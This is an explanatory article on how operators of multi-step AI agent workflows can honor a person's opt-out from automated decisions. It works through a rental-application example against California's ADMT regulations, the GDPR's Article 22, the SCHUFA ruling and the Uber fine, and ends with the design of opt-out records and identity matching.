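# Honoring individual opt-outs in multi-step AI agent workflows

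## What it means to opt out of automated handling, and why agent workflows make it harder

A person opts out of automated handling by refusing to have some or all automated processing applied to their case. For example, someone applying for a loan, a job, a university place or a home may ask that a human make the decision. Many organizations now handle these applications with AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps and pass parts of it to other software, other agents and outside companies. A clerk could once honor a refusal by moving a folder to another tray, but an organization that uses agents has to apply the refusal at every step that involves the case, including steps that run on another company's computers.

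### What the person refuses

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. It "substantially replaces" the decision when a business acts on the output without human involvement. For involvement to count, the human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. The right to opt out concerns significant decisions, a category that covers lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Rejecting an applicant solely because a flat is no longer vacant is not a significant decision.

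Under this definition, a manager who approves whoever tops a ranked list without opening the files has left the decision to the software. The manager makes the decision personally when they weigh a computed score against the rest of the file and can overrule it. Some people who refuse "a machine decision" would accept that arrangement, but others don't want any software to read their bank statements. The operator, the organization that runs the workflow and is responsible for it, therefore has to find out which uses of software each person is refusing.

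Opting out of automated handling differs from several similar-sounding requests, such as refusing to talk to a chatbot. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from January 1, 2027 businesses in California must try to connect customers who ask for a person to one within 15 minutes, or call them back. When a California State Assembly committee analyzed the bill, it covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, except certain utilities. Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, reported that shoppers in the European Union will soon have a comparable right. These rules concern who answers the customer, and that person may still be relaying a decision made by software.

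A person can also refuse the sale of their data. Web users often do this through Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser setting that adds a machine-readable signal to each request the browser sends. Under the California regulations, an opt-out preference signal like this covers the sale and sharing of data, but not automated decisions. Someone who turns on GPC has therefore not asked a landlord to have a human read their application. The regulations also don't accept a cookie banner alone as a way to opt out of ADMT, because cookies concern the collection of data and not necessarily its use in a decision.

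Refusing to let a company train AI models on one's data is also separate from opting out of automated handling. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of the preferences that people should be able to express to agents, and it puts training, fine-tuning and evaluation in a different category from advertising and sale. A landlord could keep an applicant's file out of every training set and still let an agent reject the applicant. The taxonomy omits deletion, which acts on data that an organization already holds, while the taxonomy's categories govern what the organization may do next. If an operator answered an opt-out by deleting the file, the human reviewer would have nothing on which to base a decision.

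A person who opts out of automated decisions needs an employee to read their file, but one common privacy setting limits human review. Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026 and found that 6 of them let users opt out of having employees and contractors read their conversations. An operator that stored both kinds of request as a single "strict privacy" flag could prevent human review in the cases that require it.

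### How an agent workflow is put together

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software lets it make tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a program, such as one that searches a database, opens a file, or sends an email. The software runs the program and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to determine its next step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this surrounding software the harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use, whose credentials it uses, and whether a requested command runs.

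The model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The window holds the instructions, the documents the agent has opened and the results so far. Text outside the window can't affect the next step unless a tool call brings it back. When a long task has nearly filled the window, the harness may replace older material with a summary, a process called context compaction.

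In larger jobs, an orchestrator agent divides the task among subagents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses the running example of an assistant that retrieves approved records, drafts a report from them, delegates the review and sends the result to someone outside the organization. The assistant can process the records locally or send them to another company's hosted service. The orchestrator makes this choice during the run and revises its plan as results arrive, so nobody can list every recipient beforehand.

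Two protocols carry most of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. In A2A, an orchestrator reads a remote agent's "agent card", a published description of what that agent can do and how to reach it, and then sends the agent a task. Of the 22 large technology and AI companies that Kochar and colleagues examined, 16 use MCP in their own products and 5 use A2A.

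Kochar and colleagues also explain why an opt-out is harder to pass along in agent workflows than on the web. All of a person's web requests go through the browser, so one browser setting can mark every request. An agent that receives a task over A2A can itself become an orchestrator and call further agents, and the person who started the task usually knows only the first agent.

### Maria's application

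Maria applies to rent a flat and has told the property manager that she does not want a machine to decide. The property manager is the operator, and it handles applications with five agents, one of which belongs to an outside vendor. The intake agent is also the orchestrator.

| Step | Who runs it | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Property manager | Application form and attachments | A file on the applicant, and tasks for the other agents |
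| Income subagent | Property manager | Bank statements | A monthly income figure |
| Screening agent | Outside vendor | Identity details and the income figure | A screening score |
| Ranking agent | Property manager | Scores and incomes of all applicants | An ordered list |
| Letter agent | Property manager | The ordered list | An offer or a rejection |

An employee in the leasing office starts the run with an instruction such as "process this week's applications for the flat on the third floor", which makes that employee the agents' user. Maria never types anything to the agents and may not know how many there are.

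The system can miss Maria's refusal even when no agent makes a mistake. Suppose she sent it from her personal email address under her everyday name, then applied through a web portal with her full legal name and a work address. The property manager keeps an opt-out registry, its authoritative record of who has refused what and since when. A search of the registry using the portal details finds no match, so the agents process her application like any other.

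If the search does find her, the intake agent still has to send the bank statements to the income subagent. Its message contains four files and a request for average monthly income. Neither MCP nor A2A has a dedicated field for a refusal, so unless somebody has built one, the subagent receives no record of hers. This omission may do little harm here, since adding up salary payments doesn't decide anything by itself. It is more serious in the message to the screening vendor, because the vendor returns a score.

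The property manager can see little of the vendor's side of the workflow, and Maria can see none of it. The screening agent might call another company's agent for court records, or send its prompts through a routing service that forwards them to the cheapest model provider. The refusal would have to be passed on again at each of these points. A vendor can also change its product for all its customers at once. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* reports that the share of American sites ignoring visitors' opt-out signals rose from 81% to 87% after Google disabled an Analytics feature that had let website owners keep visitor data away from its advertising network. The timing does not prove that Google's change caused the rise, and the case comes from web tracking, but many of those site owners had presumably changed nothing themselves.

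By the time the ranking agent runs, a table row with an income and a score represents Maria. Both are derived data, which means anything computed from a person's data, including summaries and entries in an agent's memory. If the property manager locks her application but not the table built from it, the ranking agent will still rank her without opening her file. ITPro describes a related marketing example in which an agent is properly authorized to read customer records in one system and write to another. When it moves a customer's data from the first to the second, it uses the data for a new purpose that the customer never agreed to.

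The property manager might instead write the refusal into the agents' instructions, saying that this applicant wants a human decision and that they must not score or rank her. That instruction then shares the context window with dozens of applications and has to be kept in every compaction. If a summary keeps the incomes and the list of missing documents but drops the instruction, the run will continue without an error message.

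Maria may also opt out after the process has started. If she refuses on Wednesday and the vendor returned her score on Tuesday, someone has to find the unfinished run, stop it, and decide what to do with the score. The letter agent's step is the last chance to catch the case. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint placed after a message has gone out comes too late to serve as consent.

### Consent withdrawn partway through

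*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in Valencia from March 11 to 13, 2026, where thirty specialists from universities, companies and government discussed late refusals among other problems. Working in three groups, they considered likely uses of agents, then the obstacles, then research directions. Their conclusions are expert judgment about where things will go wrong, and they did not measure how often it happens.

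According to Jenkins and colleagues, existing consent mechanisms treat consent as a single event in which a person agrees to an action, the service performs it, and the process ends. An agent's task doesn't end so cleanly. They give the example of an agent told to book a restaurant table. It sends the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and it tries another restaurant, but the first provider keeps the address. The same could happen to Maria if the first screening vendor timed out and the orchestrator tried a second one. Both companies would then hold her details, but only the second would appear in the result.

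When a user withdraws consent partway through a delegated task, the withdrawal may not reach every agent involved, and any agent that hasn't received it continues as though the consent still held. Recipients further along may already have stored the data. Jenkins and colleagues warn that consent without a defined scope can spread indefinitely and draw people into dealings with parties they never meant to authorize.

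Maria's case differs because she refused and had no consent to withdraw, but the technical fault is the same. In both cases, the workflow treats missing information about the person's wishes as permission, so an agent that receives none goes ahead.

The workshop's participants expected that asking for consent at every step would fail as cookie banners did, because people learn to click the requests away. They saw more promise in hybrid designs, in which fixed code blocks certain actions and the model stays flexible elsewhere. They also discussed bystanders, who are affected by an agent's actions but have never dealt with it, and left open whose consent should govern in those cases.

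### The user and the opted-out person

Maria is close to being one of those bystanders. She knows about the application, but she has no account with the agents, no settings page and no way to see their instructions. Most research on privacy preferences for agents starts from users who have their own agent and are better placed than Maria. For instance, the autonomy category in Kochar and colleagues' taxonomy covers decisions that an agent makes on behalf of its user, whereas the ranking agent makes a decision about Maria on behalf of somebody else.

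Other studies share that starting point. *PrivacySIM* (2026) draws on an earlier survey in which 203 Americans imagined training a personal assistant in 2049 and rated how freely it could pass different data to different apps, from "always share" to "never share". Answers varied widely between people, and the same person would share their location for one purpose but not for another. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) is about the boundaries people draw when their agent shares information about them. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as personal agents and found that the user's consent rules were among the pressures that mattered most.

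Some of this work applies to Maria's case. A message format that can carry a user's preference can also carry her refusal, and the survey's finding about context is a reason to ask her exactly what she objects to. But the incentives are different. A personal agent that respects its user's preference is doing what its user wants. When the leasing office's agents respect Maria's refusal, their user has to read her file by hand and the week's work slows down. Maria also cannot watch the run and correct it, as the owner of a personal agent sometimes can. Even users may not be well protected. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that safeguards designed for one person dealing with one agent may be inadequate once several agents interact.

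Neighboring fields have some research on people who are not users. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined whether the privacy policies of 20 smart-home brands explicitly recognized that a device may record visitors and other non-users. A vague reference to "other individuals" did not count. The closest work on agents is by Shi and DiFranzo, who stress that a delegated task can affect people other than the person who delegates it, and that an operator can hold a complete technical record of a run while the affected person has no notice of it and no way to get a correction. In 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, they found tool use clearly described in 40, monitoring records in 37, and a way for someone to challenge what the agent had done in one. They chose the 63 for their technical detail and counted only what the documents disclosed, so some of these systems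 may have complaint procedures missing from the documents.

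## What the law requires once a person has opted out

Whether the property manager must honor Maria's refusal depends largely on where the flat is. California has the most detailed rule, in section 7221 of the regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) enforces. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for significant decisions must comply from January 1, 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions even when nobody has objected.

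### California's section 7221

Before a business uses ADMT for a significant decision, it must give people a "Pre-use Notice", no later than when it collects the data it plans to process. In the notice, the business must name the specific decision, explain the right to opt out, and describe how it will decide the cases of people who opt out. The property manager therefore needs a working process for staff to decide applications without ADMT before it publishes its application form.

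The business must offer at least two ways to opt out. If it deals with people online, one of them must be an interactive form linked from the notice. It may let Maria choose which uses of ADMT to refuse, but only if it also offers a single option that covers all of them. It can't make her open an account or require the identity checks that apply to a deletion request, although it may ask for the details it needs to find her file. It can deny a request that it reasonably believes is fraudulent if it has documented that belief and explains it to the requester.

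If Maria opts out before the business has started processing her information with the ADMT, the business must not start. If she opts out afterwards, it must stop "as soon as feasibly possible", and no later than 15 business days after it receives her request. It must also notify every service provider, contractor or other person to whom it gave her information for processing with that ADMT, and instruct them to comply within the same time frame. If the property manager waits until business day 14 to notify its vendor, the vendor has one business day left to comply.

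The business then has to give Maria a way to confirm that it processed her request. Because this duty covers only the request, a web page showing "opt-out processed" would probably satisfy the wording even if nobody had checked what the screening agent did. The business also may not retaliate against her, and it must generally wait at least 12 months before asking her to consent to the ADMT she refused.

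### When a business can decline to offer an opt-out

A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the ADMT's output and must consider whatever the applicant sends in support of the appeal. Any business can use this exception for any kind of significant decision. If the property manager used it and explained in its notice how to appeal, it could run Maria's application through all five agents despite her refusal.

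An appeal is more demanding for her than an opt-out because the business must first verify her identity. Section 7021 of the regulations gives the business 45 calendar days to respond, which it can extend to 90. A landlord with one vacant flat will usually have let it by then, so even a reviewer with full authority to change the decision may have no flat to offer her.

Two further exceptions concern work and education. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out for hiring and admissions decisions if it uses the ADMT solely to assess how well the person would perform, and if the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay. The regulations' definition of performance excludes an applicant's interest in joining a union, so a hiring tool that scores such interest doesn't qualify. Neither exception covers promotion,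 demotion or dismissal, so an employer that automates dismissals must offer an opt-out or an appeal. The same is true of a landlord, lender or clinic that automates its significant decisions.

### Data outside the California rules

The regulations implement the California Consumer Privacy Act and apply only where the act does. The act covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use, so a landlord with a few flats may have no duties under it. Section 1798.145 of the California Civil Code also exempts several kinds of data that federal law already governs, and one of these exemptions matters a great deal to Maria.

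The exemption concerns the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports and background checks. A company that compiles reports on prospective tenants normally counts as a "consumer reporting agency" under that law. The California act doesn't apply to the extent that the federal act regulates what the agency and its customers do with a report. Maria's screening score is probably exempt for this reason. Federal law entitles her to a notice if the landlord rejects her because of the report and lets her dispute errors in it, but it gives her no right to refuse the scoring.

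The exemption for financial data matters less here. It covers information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which regulates how financial institutions handle customer data. The bank's own copy of Maria's statements is exempt, but the copy she uploads to a landlord generally isn't, so the California rules still apply to the income subagent's work. California similarly exempts patient records that providers and insurers hold under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or under the state's own medical privacy act. If Maria attached a doctor's letter to explain why she needs a lift, the landlord normally couldn't claim the HIPAA exemption for it.

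Section 7221 may require the property manager to keep Maria out of its own ranking, but it does not cover the vendor's score, which could easily decide her application. It is unclear how far the credit-reporting exemption still applies to the score once the ranking agent has combined it with an income figure from another source. An operator that wants to honor her opt-out in full will have to go beyond the California rules and require the vendor by contract to honor it too.

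### What "that ADMT" means in an agent workflow

Section 7221 repeatedly refers to "that ADMT", as though a business used one identifiable product, but an orchestrator may choose a different model or tool on each run. Suppose Maria opts out while the ranking agent runs on one company's model, and the property manager switches to another company's model a week later. On a narrow reading, the new model is a different ADMT and her opt-out doesn't cover it.

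Some of the regulations' examples support counting products separately. They describe an employer that screens résumés with one program and evaluates applicants' voices and facial expressions with another, and they treat this as "multiple ADMTs for a single purpose". But the right itself applies to "the use of ADMT to make a significant decision", with no reference to a particular product, and every business that offers the opt-out must include the option to refuse all such uses. If Maria chose that option, her refusal still applies after a change of model. Counting products separately would also let a business cancel opt-outs by updating its software, which can hardly be the purpose of the rule. No court has settled the point, since the duties have not yet begun. The safer course for an operator is to attach the refusal to the decision, such as who gets the third-floor flat, and apply it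 to any software that contributes to that decision.

This approach can also restrict more than the law requires. The regulations exclude calculators, spreadsheets and databases that don't replace human decision-making. After Maria opts out, a manager could still look at the income figure, and even the ranking, while deciding her case personally. If she objects to any software reading her bank statements, section 7221 doesn't give her a right to prevent it.

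The limit of 15 business days, or three weeks, is poorly suited to AI agents because a run like this one can finish in minutes. The limit helps someone whose employer scores their work every day, because the scoring must stop. It would also protect Maria against later uses of the same system, such as a renewal check or an application for another flat from the same company. But it does little for her current application. Section 7221 doesn't require a business to reverse a decision it completed before the opt-out arrived, or to discard the score.

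The shorter standard, "as soon as feasibly possible", therefore matters more than the 15 days. Feasibility depends partly on what the operator has built. If the property manager can halt a run with one command, it would struggle to justify letting the letter agent finish two hours after Maria's message arrived. A company with no such control could argue that stopping took longer, and so benefit from having left the control out. If the agents begin as soon as an applicant presses "submit", applicants can opt out in advance only on the form itself. A short delay before the run would give people time to read the notice.

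### Objecting under the GDPR

The GDPR contains two relevant rights. The first, in Article 22, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces how regulators have read it. Their 2017 guidelines required human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review", so a decision still falls under Article 22 if a manager just signs off every ranking. The guidelines also treated the article as a prohibition. On that reading, the property manager needs a legal ground before automating the decision, even if Maria never opts out.

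There are three such grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. Maria's refusal rules out consent but not the contract ground, although regulators read "necessary" strictly. They accept in their guidelines that an employer facing tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. Using software to screen twenty applications for one flat would be much harder to defend. A business that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

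The right to object under Article 21 can cover processing that doesn't produce a decision, such as calculating an income figure for a human to read. It applies when the operator's legal basis is its own legitimate interests or a public task. Maria would have to give reasons relating to her situation, and the operator would have to stop unless it could show compelling grounds that override her interests or needed the data for a legal claim. For direct marketing, the right is absolute. But if the property manager processes her file because she applied for a lease, its legal basis is probably taking the steps leading to a contract, so Article 21 wouldn't apply.

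An operator has no automatic duty to tell other companies that a person has objected or asked for a human decision. Article 19 requires it to inform each recipient of the data only when it corrects, erases or restricts that data. Even then, it doesn't have to if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An objection can trigger these notices indirectly. The person can demand that the operator restrict the data while it considers whether its grounds for using the data override the objection, and a successful objection can lead to erasure.

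A drawback of restriction is that the operator may store Maria's data but do little else with it without her consent, so she would also have to agree to a human reading her file. California's rule is simpler on this point because it requires the business to pass a late opt-out to the companies processing her data. Under the GDPR, the property manager could still instruct a vendor that processes data only on its behalf, but it has less control over a vendor that sets its own purposes, as credit bureaus usually do.

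### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if only the last step in a workflow counted as a decision. The vendor could claim it only supplied a number, and the landlord could claim a person signed the letter. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting how likely she was to repay. When she asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score, it described its methods only in general terms and withheld the rest as a trade secret.

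The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The court was also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision, because they would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. As Rijo notes, the ruling brought credit bureaus themselves under Article 22, along with the lenders that use their scores.

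In Europe, the ruling means that the screening vendor could be the decision-maker in Maria's case. That depends on how the ranking agent uses the vendor's score, and the vendor may never see that agent. If the agent gives the score little weight next to income and references, the vendor has probably supplied only one piece of evidence. If somebody changes the agent's instructions so that it drops every applicant below 600, the same score becomes a decision about Maria. An orchestrator that revises its plan during a run could make that change without anyone at either company choosing it. The ruling concerned a probability score, and courts have yet to decide how it applies to other intermediate outputs, such as a summary that describes an applicant as "high risk".

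In February 2025 the same court clarified what people can ask about such decisions. Rijo reports that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims trade secrets, it must submit that claim to a court or the competent authority rather than simply refuse to explain. For an agent that works differently on each run, a description of the usual process may not be enough.

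### The Uber fine

The largest test of Article 22 so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority's summary, in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes fully automated decisions that temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. It concluded that Uber had since stopped the violations, which dated from 2018 to 2022.

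Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, which carries a Reuters report, the company said fraud suspensions were usually brief and it had never automated permanent deactivations. The authority counted even temporary blocks as significant decisions, because drivers couldn't earn through Uber while blocked. If the courts uphold that view, an operator can't avoid Article 22 just by promising to correct wrong decisions quickly.

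Uber's violation did not depend on any driver having opted out, which fits the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. The case also shows that enforcement can be slow. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, dates the drivers' collective complaint to 2020, six years before the fine. A human rights association acted for the more than 170 drivers who took part. A single rejected tenant would find it harder to start such a case.

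### Changes in Europe, Britain and Colorado

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The package would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The property manager could then rely on the contract ground for a single flat, and Maria would be left with only the right to human intervention afterwards.

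The amendments are not yet law, so the present Article 22 still applies. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, October 21, 2026). Three-way negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

Britain has already made a similar change. Rijo reports that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in UK law on February 5, 2026. Companies there may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. A British applicant can therefore have a human review the case, but usually only after the software has decided it.

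Colorado repealed its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the replacement applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. This wording covers more than California's. If a manager carefully reviews Maria's file and gives some weight to the vendor's score, the software is no longer ADMT in California, but it may still have materially influenced the decision under Colorado's law. The act mainly requires transparency and documentation, and it gives consumers certain rights. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the state's Attorney General must adopt rules on the required disclosures by the same date. A separate statute, the Colorado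 Privacy Act, gave residents a right to opt out of profiling for consequential decisions in 2023.

The new European right to reach a human may be narrower than news coverage suggests. Wilson described it as a right for shoppers to speak to someone by phone. But the Irish Department of Finance is implementing the rules, which suggests that they come from a 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance. Under that directive, a customer who uses an online tool such as a chatbot while arranging a loan or an insurance policy can ask for a human. The directive doesn't give that right to customers returning ordinary goods such as shoes.

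The table compares the rules by setting. The list of areas Colorado covers comes from Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

| Setting | California, from January 1, 2027 | European Union | Colorado's new act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Opt-out or human appeal; tenant-screening reports probably exempt | Article 22 | Covered |
| Credit | Opt-out or human appeal, but most data for personal loans is exempt | Article 22, including scores on which lenders rely heavily | Covered |
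| Hiring | Opt-out or human appeal; neither for qualifying tools that only assess ability | Article 22 | Covered |
| Health care | Opt-out or human appeal, but most patient records are exempt | Article 22, with stricter conditions for health data | Covered |
| Customer service | No ADMT opt-out unless the service makes a significant decision; large companies must connect callers to a human | Right to a human in distance financial services | Not listed |

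### Refusing beforehand or appealing afterwards

California's appeal exception reflects a wider disagreement. Business groups generally prefer to let software decide and have humans review contested decisions, while consumer and worker advocates want people to be able to opt out before software decides.

Part of the dispute was about which decisions the rule should cover. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, told the CPPA that its draft regulations created opt-out rights that the statute didn't contain. It wanted the opt-out limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. The draft had also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the final version dropped that category. In its replies to comments, the CPPA said the final definition targeted use of the technology without human involvement, which it considered higher-risk. Businesses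 largely won this point, and a landlord can now avoid the opt-out by having a manager properly review each case.

The practical argument for appeals is that they take less staff time than opt-outs. If 200 people apply and five contest the result, a reviewer reads five files and can see what the software produced in each. With an opt-out, the business has to run a second process for everyone who refuses, including people the software would have accepted, and keep the two processes consistent so that neither group has an easier route to the flat. This could be a serious burden for a small leasing office.

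The argument for letting people refuse automated handling beforehand is strongest when only one applicant can succeed. A bank that wrongly rejects a loan can usually still make it a month later, and a quick appeal repairs much of the harm. A landlord who wrongly rejects an applicant can't offer them the home once another tenant has moved in. Appeals also depend on rejected applicants realizing they have grounds to complain and making the effort to do so. By then the vendor has their data, and the reviewer starts from a file that already contains a rejection. For someone who objects to automated handling itself, an appeal comes too late even if it succeeds.

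A landlord could reduce the difference by holding the flat until the time for appeals has passed, or by having a human review rejections before the letters go out, but Section 7221 doesn't require either. Agent workflows also make the appeal exception more attractive to operators, because the property manager can offer an appeal by adding a trained reviewer at the end of the existing workflow. Honoring an opt-out requires it to recognize Maria and keep her out of the automated decision at every step, including any the orchestrator adds during the run. Unless regulators narrow the exception, many Californians may see application notices that offer an appeal but no opt-out.

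## Recording the refusal and matching it to the right person

To keep Maria out of the automated decision, the property manager first needs an entry in its opt-out registry that records what she refused, and software that can reliably match that entry to her using the details on her application.

### What an opt-out record contains

A single "opted out: yes" flag leaves too much open. It doesn't show which uses of software Maria refused, or whether she refused before or after the vendor scored her. A more useful record might look like this:

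| Field | Maria's entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Name, date of birth, personal email, phone number | Finding her when she applies under other details |
| Scope | No scoring, ranking or automated decision; software may total her income | Telling staff and software which steps to block |
| Purpose | Deciding rental applications, including renewals | Keeping the refusal in force when the company changes models |
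| Time | Received March 1, 9:14; entered March 1, 11:02 | Starting the legal deadline, and comparing with the times of agent runs |
| Channel | Email to the leasing office, with her exact words | Checking whether staff understood her |
| Exceptions | None | Giving the legal reason for any automated step that continues |
| Version | Version 1; she saw the January notice | Showing what the record contained on a given day |

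People often state the scope vaguely, as in "I don't want AI involved". The operator should then apply the widest reading until someone has asked the person what they meant. That takes some staff time, but nobody can undo a score that has influenced a decision.

The record needs both the time the refusal was received and the time it was entered, because the deadline runs from receipt but software can act only on an existing entry. When Maria changes her mind, staff should keep the old version and add a new one that is as detailed as the refusal. In *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*, Anderson and McCulloh (2026) of the California Privacy Protection Agency (now CalPrivacy) propose a comparable standard for data sharing. A disclosure made at a person's direction would fall outside the rules on data sales only if the person specified the recipient, purpose and duration.

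### Using consent-record formats for a refusal

Operators can base their records on ISO/IEC TS 27560, a specification for consent records that two international standards bodies published in 2023. ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies* (2023) describes a record that the organization keeps and a "receipt" that it gives to the person, but no protocol for exchanging them. *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV* (Pandit, Krog and Lindquist, 2024) describes the record's four parts: a header that identifies the record and the person, and sections on the processing, the organizations involved, and events such as giving or withdrawing consent. It also maps each field to the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), a set of machine-readable terms. DPV comes from a community group at the web standards body W3C but is not a W3C standard.

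These formats can describe automated decision-making, but they are poorly suited to recording a refusal of it. DPV has terms for profiling and for how far a process is automated. In the ISO record, those terms belong under "processing method", which is an optional field, so a valid record can omit automation. The record must also state how long it is valid, and an opt-out that expired on a fixed date would become permission again without Maria doing anything.

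The larger problem is that the format records consent. DPV can mark consent as refused, but this only removes consent as a legal ground. A vendor that relies on a contract instead could receive such a record and reasonably continue. Maria's opt-out is a prohibition that should apply whatever legal ground the company uses. DPV also has a general concept of a rule, which Pandit and colleagues use for geographic restrictions. An operator could use it to write "no automated decision for this purpose", but its vendors would have to agree to interpret the rule the same way. The standards bodies could settle this themselves, since StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies* lists the specification as under revision in July 2026.

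### How a refusal arrives

A web form produces the clearest record because the person chooses from fixed options. Anderson and McCulloh want CalPrivacy to publish a model form that would let people exercise all their California privacy rights in one request. That would save effort, but someone who ticked every box would ask the landlord both to delete their file and to have a human read it. The operator would have to store these requests separately and ask which one the person wants first.

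Opt-out forms can also require too much information. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports a settlement with an Iowa company that allegedly required unnecessary information from people opting out. A landlord can reduce this risk by making the extra identifiers optional and explaining that they help staff find the person's file.

When someone opts out by phone or letter, an employee types in the details, so a misheard surname can end up in the registry. Reading the entry back to the caller catches most such errors. For a letter, the employee should enter the day it arrived and attach a scan.

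Refusals in free text are harder to recognize. While arranging a viewing with the landlord's chatbot, Maria might write, "I'd rather a person decided this." The chatbot could take that as a request to speak to someone about the viewing, connect her to an employee, and record nothing. Under the GDPR she can object in any form, including a chat message. In California, where businesses designate the methods for opting out, it is less clear that her remark starts the 15-day deadline. A cautious operator would have the agent save her exact words, add a provisional entry, and show her the opt-out form. The agent should be able to add entries but not remove them, so that a misunderstanding or a forged sentence in an attachment can't cancel someone's refusal.

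California also lets an authorized representative submit the opt-out for Maria with her signed permission. If a housing charity emails the request and the registry stores the charity's address as hers, a later search for her own address will find nothing, and a search for the charity's address may return her record even when the search concerns another client. Representatives already complain of obstacles. CalPrivacy received more than 40 written comments on these rules and on preference signals, and Anderson and McCulloh describe the recommendations on verifying representatives as mixed.

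The representative could soon be software. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, predict that people will use cheap AI agents to reject privacy terms they dislike. Their article is about contracts, but an agent that can reject a clause could also read a landlord's notice and fill in the opt-out form. They cite a 2019 system, trained on fifty consumer contracts, that detected 80% of potentially unfair clauses. Current models would probably do better.

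Pasquale and Carter worry more about whose interests the agent will serve. Large companies could distribute lenient agents, and app stores could rank those above strict ones. An applicant with such an agent might believe it had opted them out when it had accepted the landlord's terms. Operators, meanwhile, may mistake thousands of opt-outs from one AI service for an attack. Anderson and McCulloh propose banning repeated CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and limiting when a business may block an email or IP address. Both changes would make requests easier for AI agents to submit.

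### Matching Maria to her record

Maria applied under a different name and email address from those in her opt-out, so a search for an exact match on either will miss her. The usual first step is to standardize both sets of details. CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* sets out how data brokers must do this for the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which Californians can use to tell brokers to delete their data and stop selling it. Brokers must put names in lowercase and remove punctuation, so "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez". They must also reduce phone numbers to ten digits and ZIP codes to five.

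Standardizing removes differences in typing, but it can't reconcile two different surnames. To match records despite such differences, software has to weigh the details that agree against those that don't. In an example with invented figures, a property company has files on a million people, 50,000 of whom have opted out. When comparing two records, it estimates how often each detail would agree or differ as it does here if the records belonged to the same person, and how often it would if they belonged to different people. The ratio of the two estimates is the strength of the evidence.

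| Detail | Maria's two records | Same person | Different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Agree | 98% | 1 in 20,000 | 19,600 |
| First name | Agree | 95% | 1 in 200 | 190 |
| Surname | Differ | 10% | Nearly 100% | 0.1 |
| Email | Differ | 40% | Nearly 100% | 0.4 |
| Home ZIP code | Agree | 80% | 1 in 500 | 400 |

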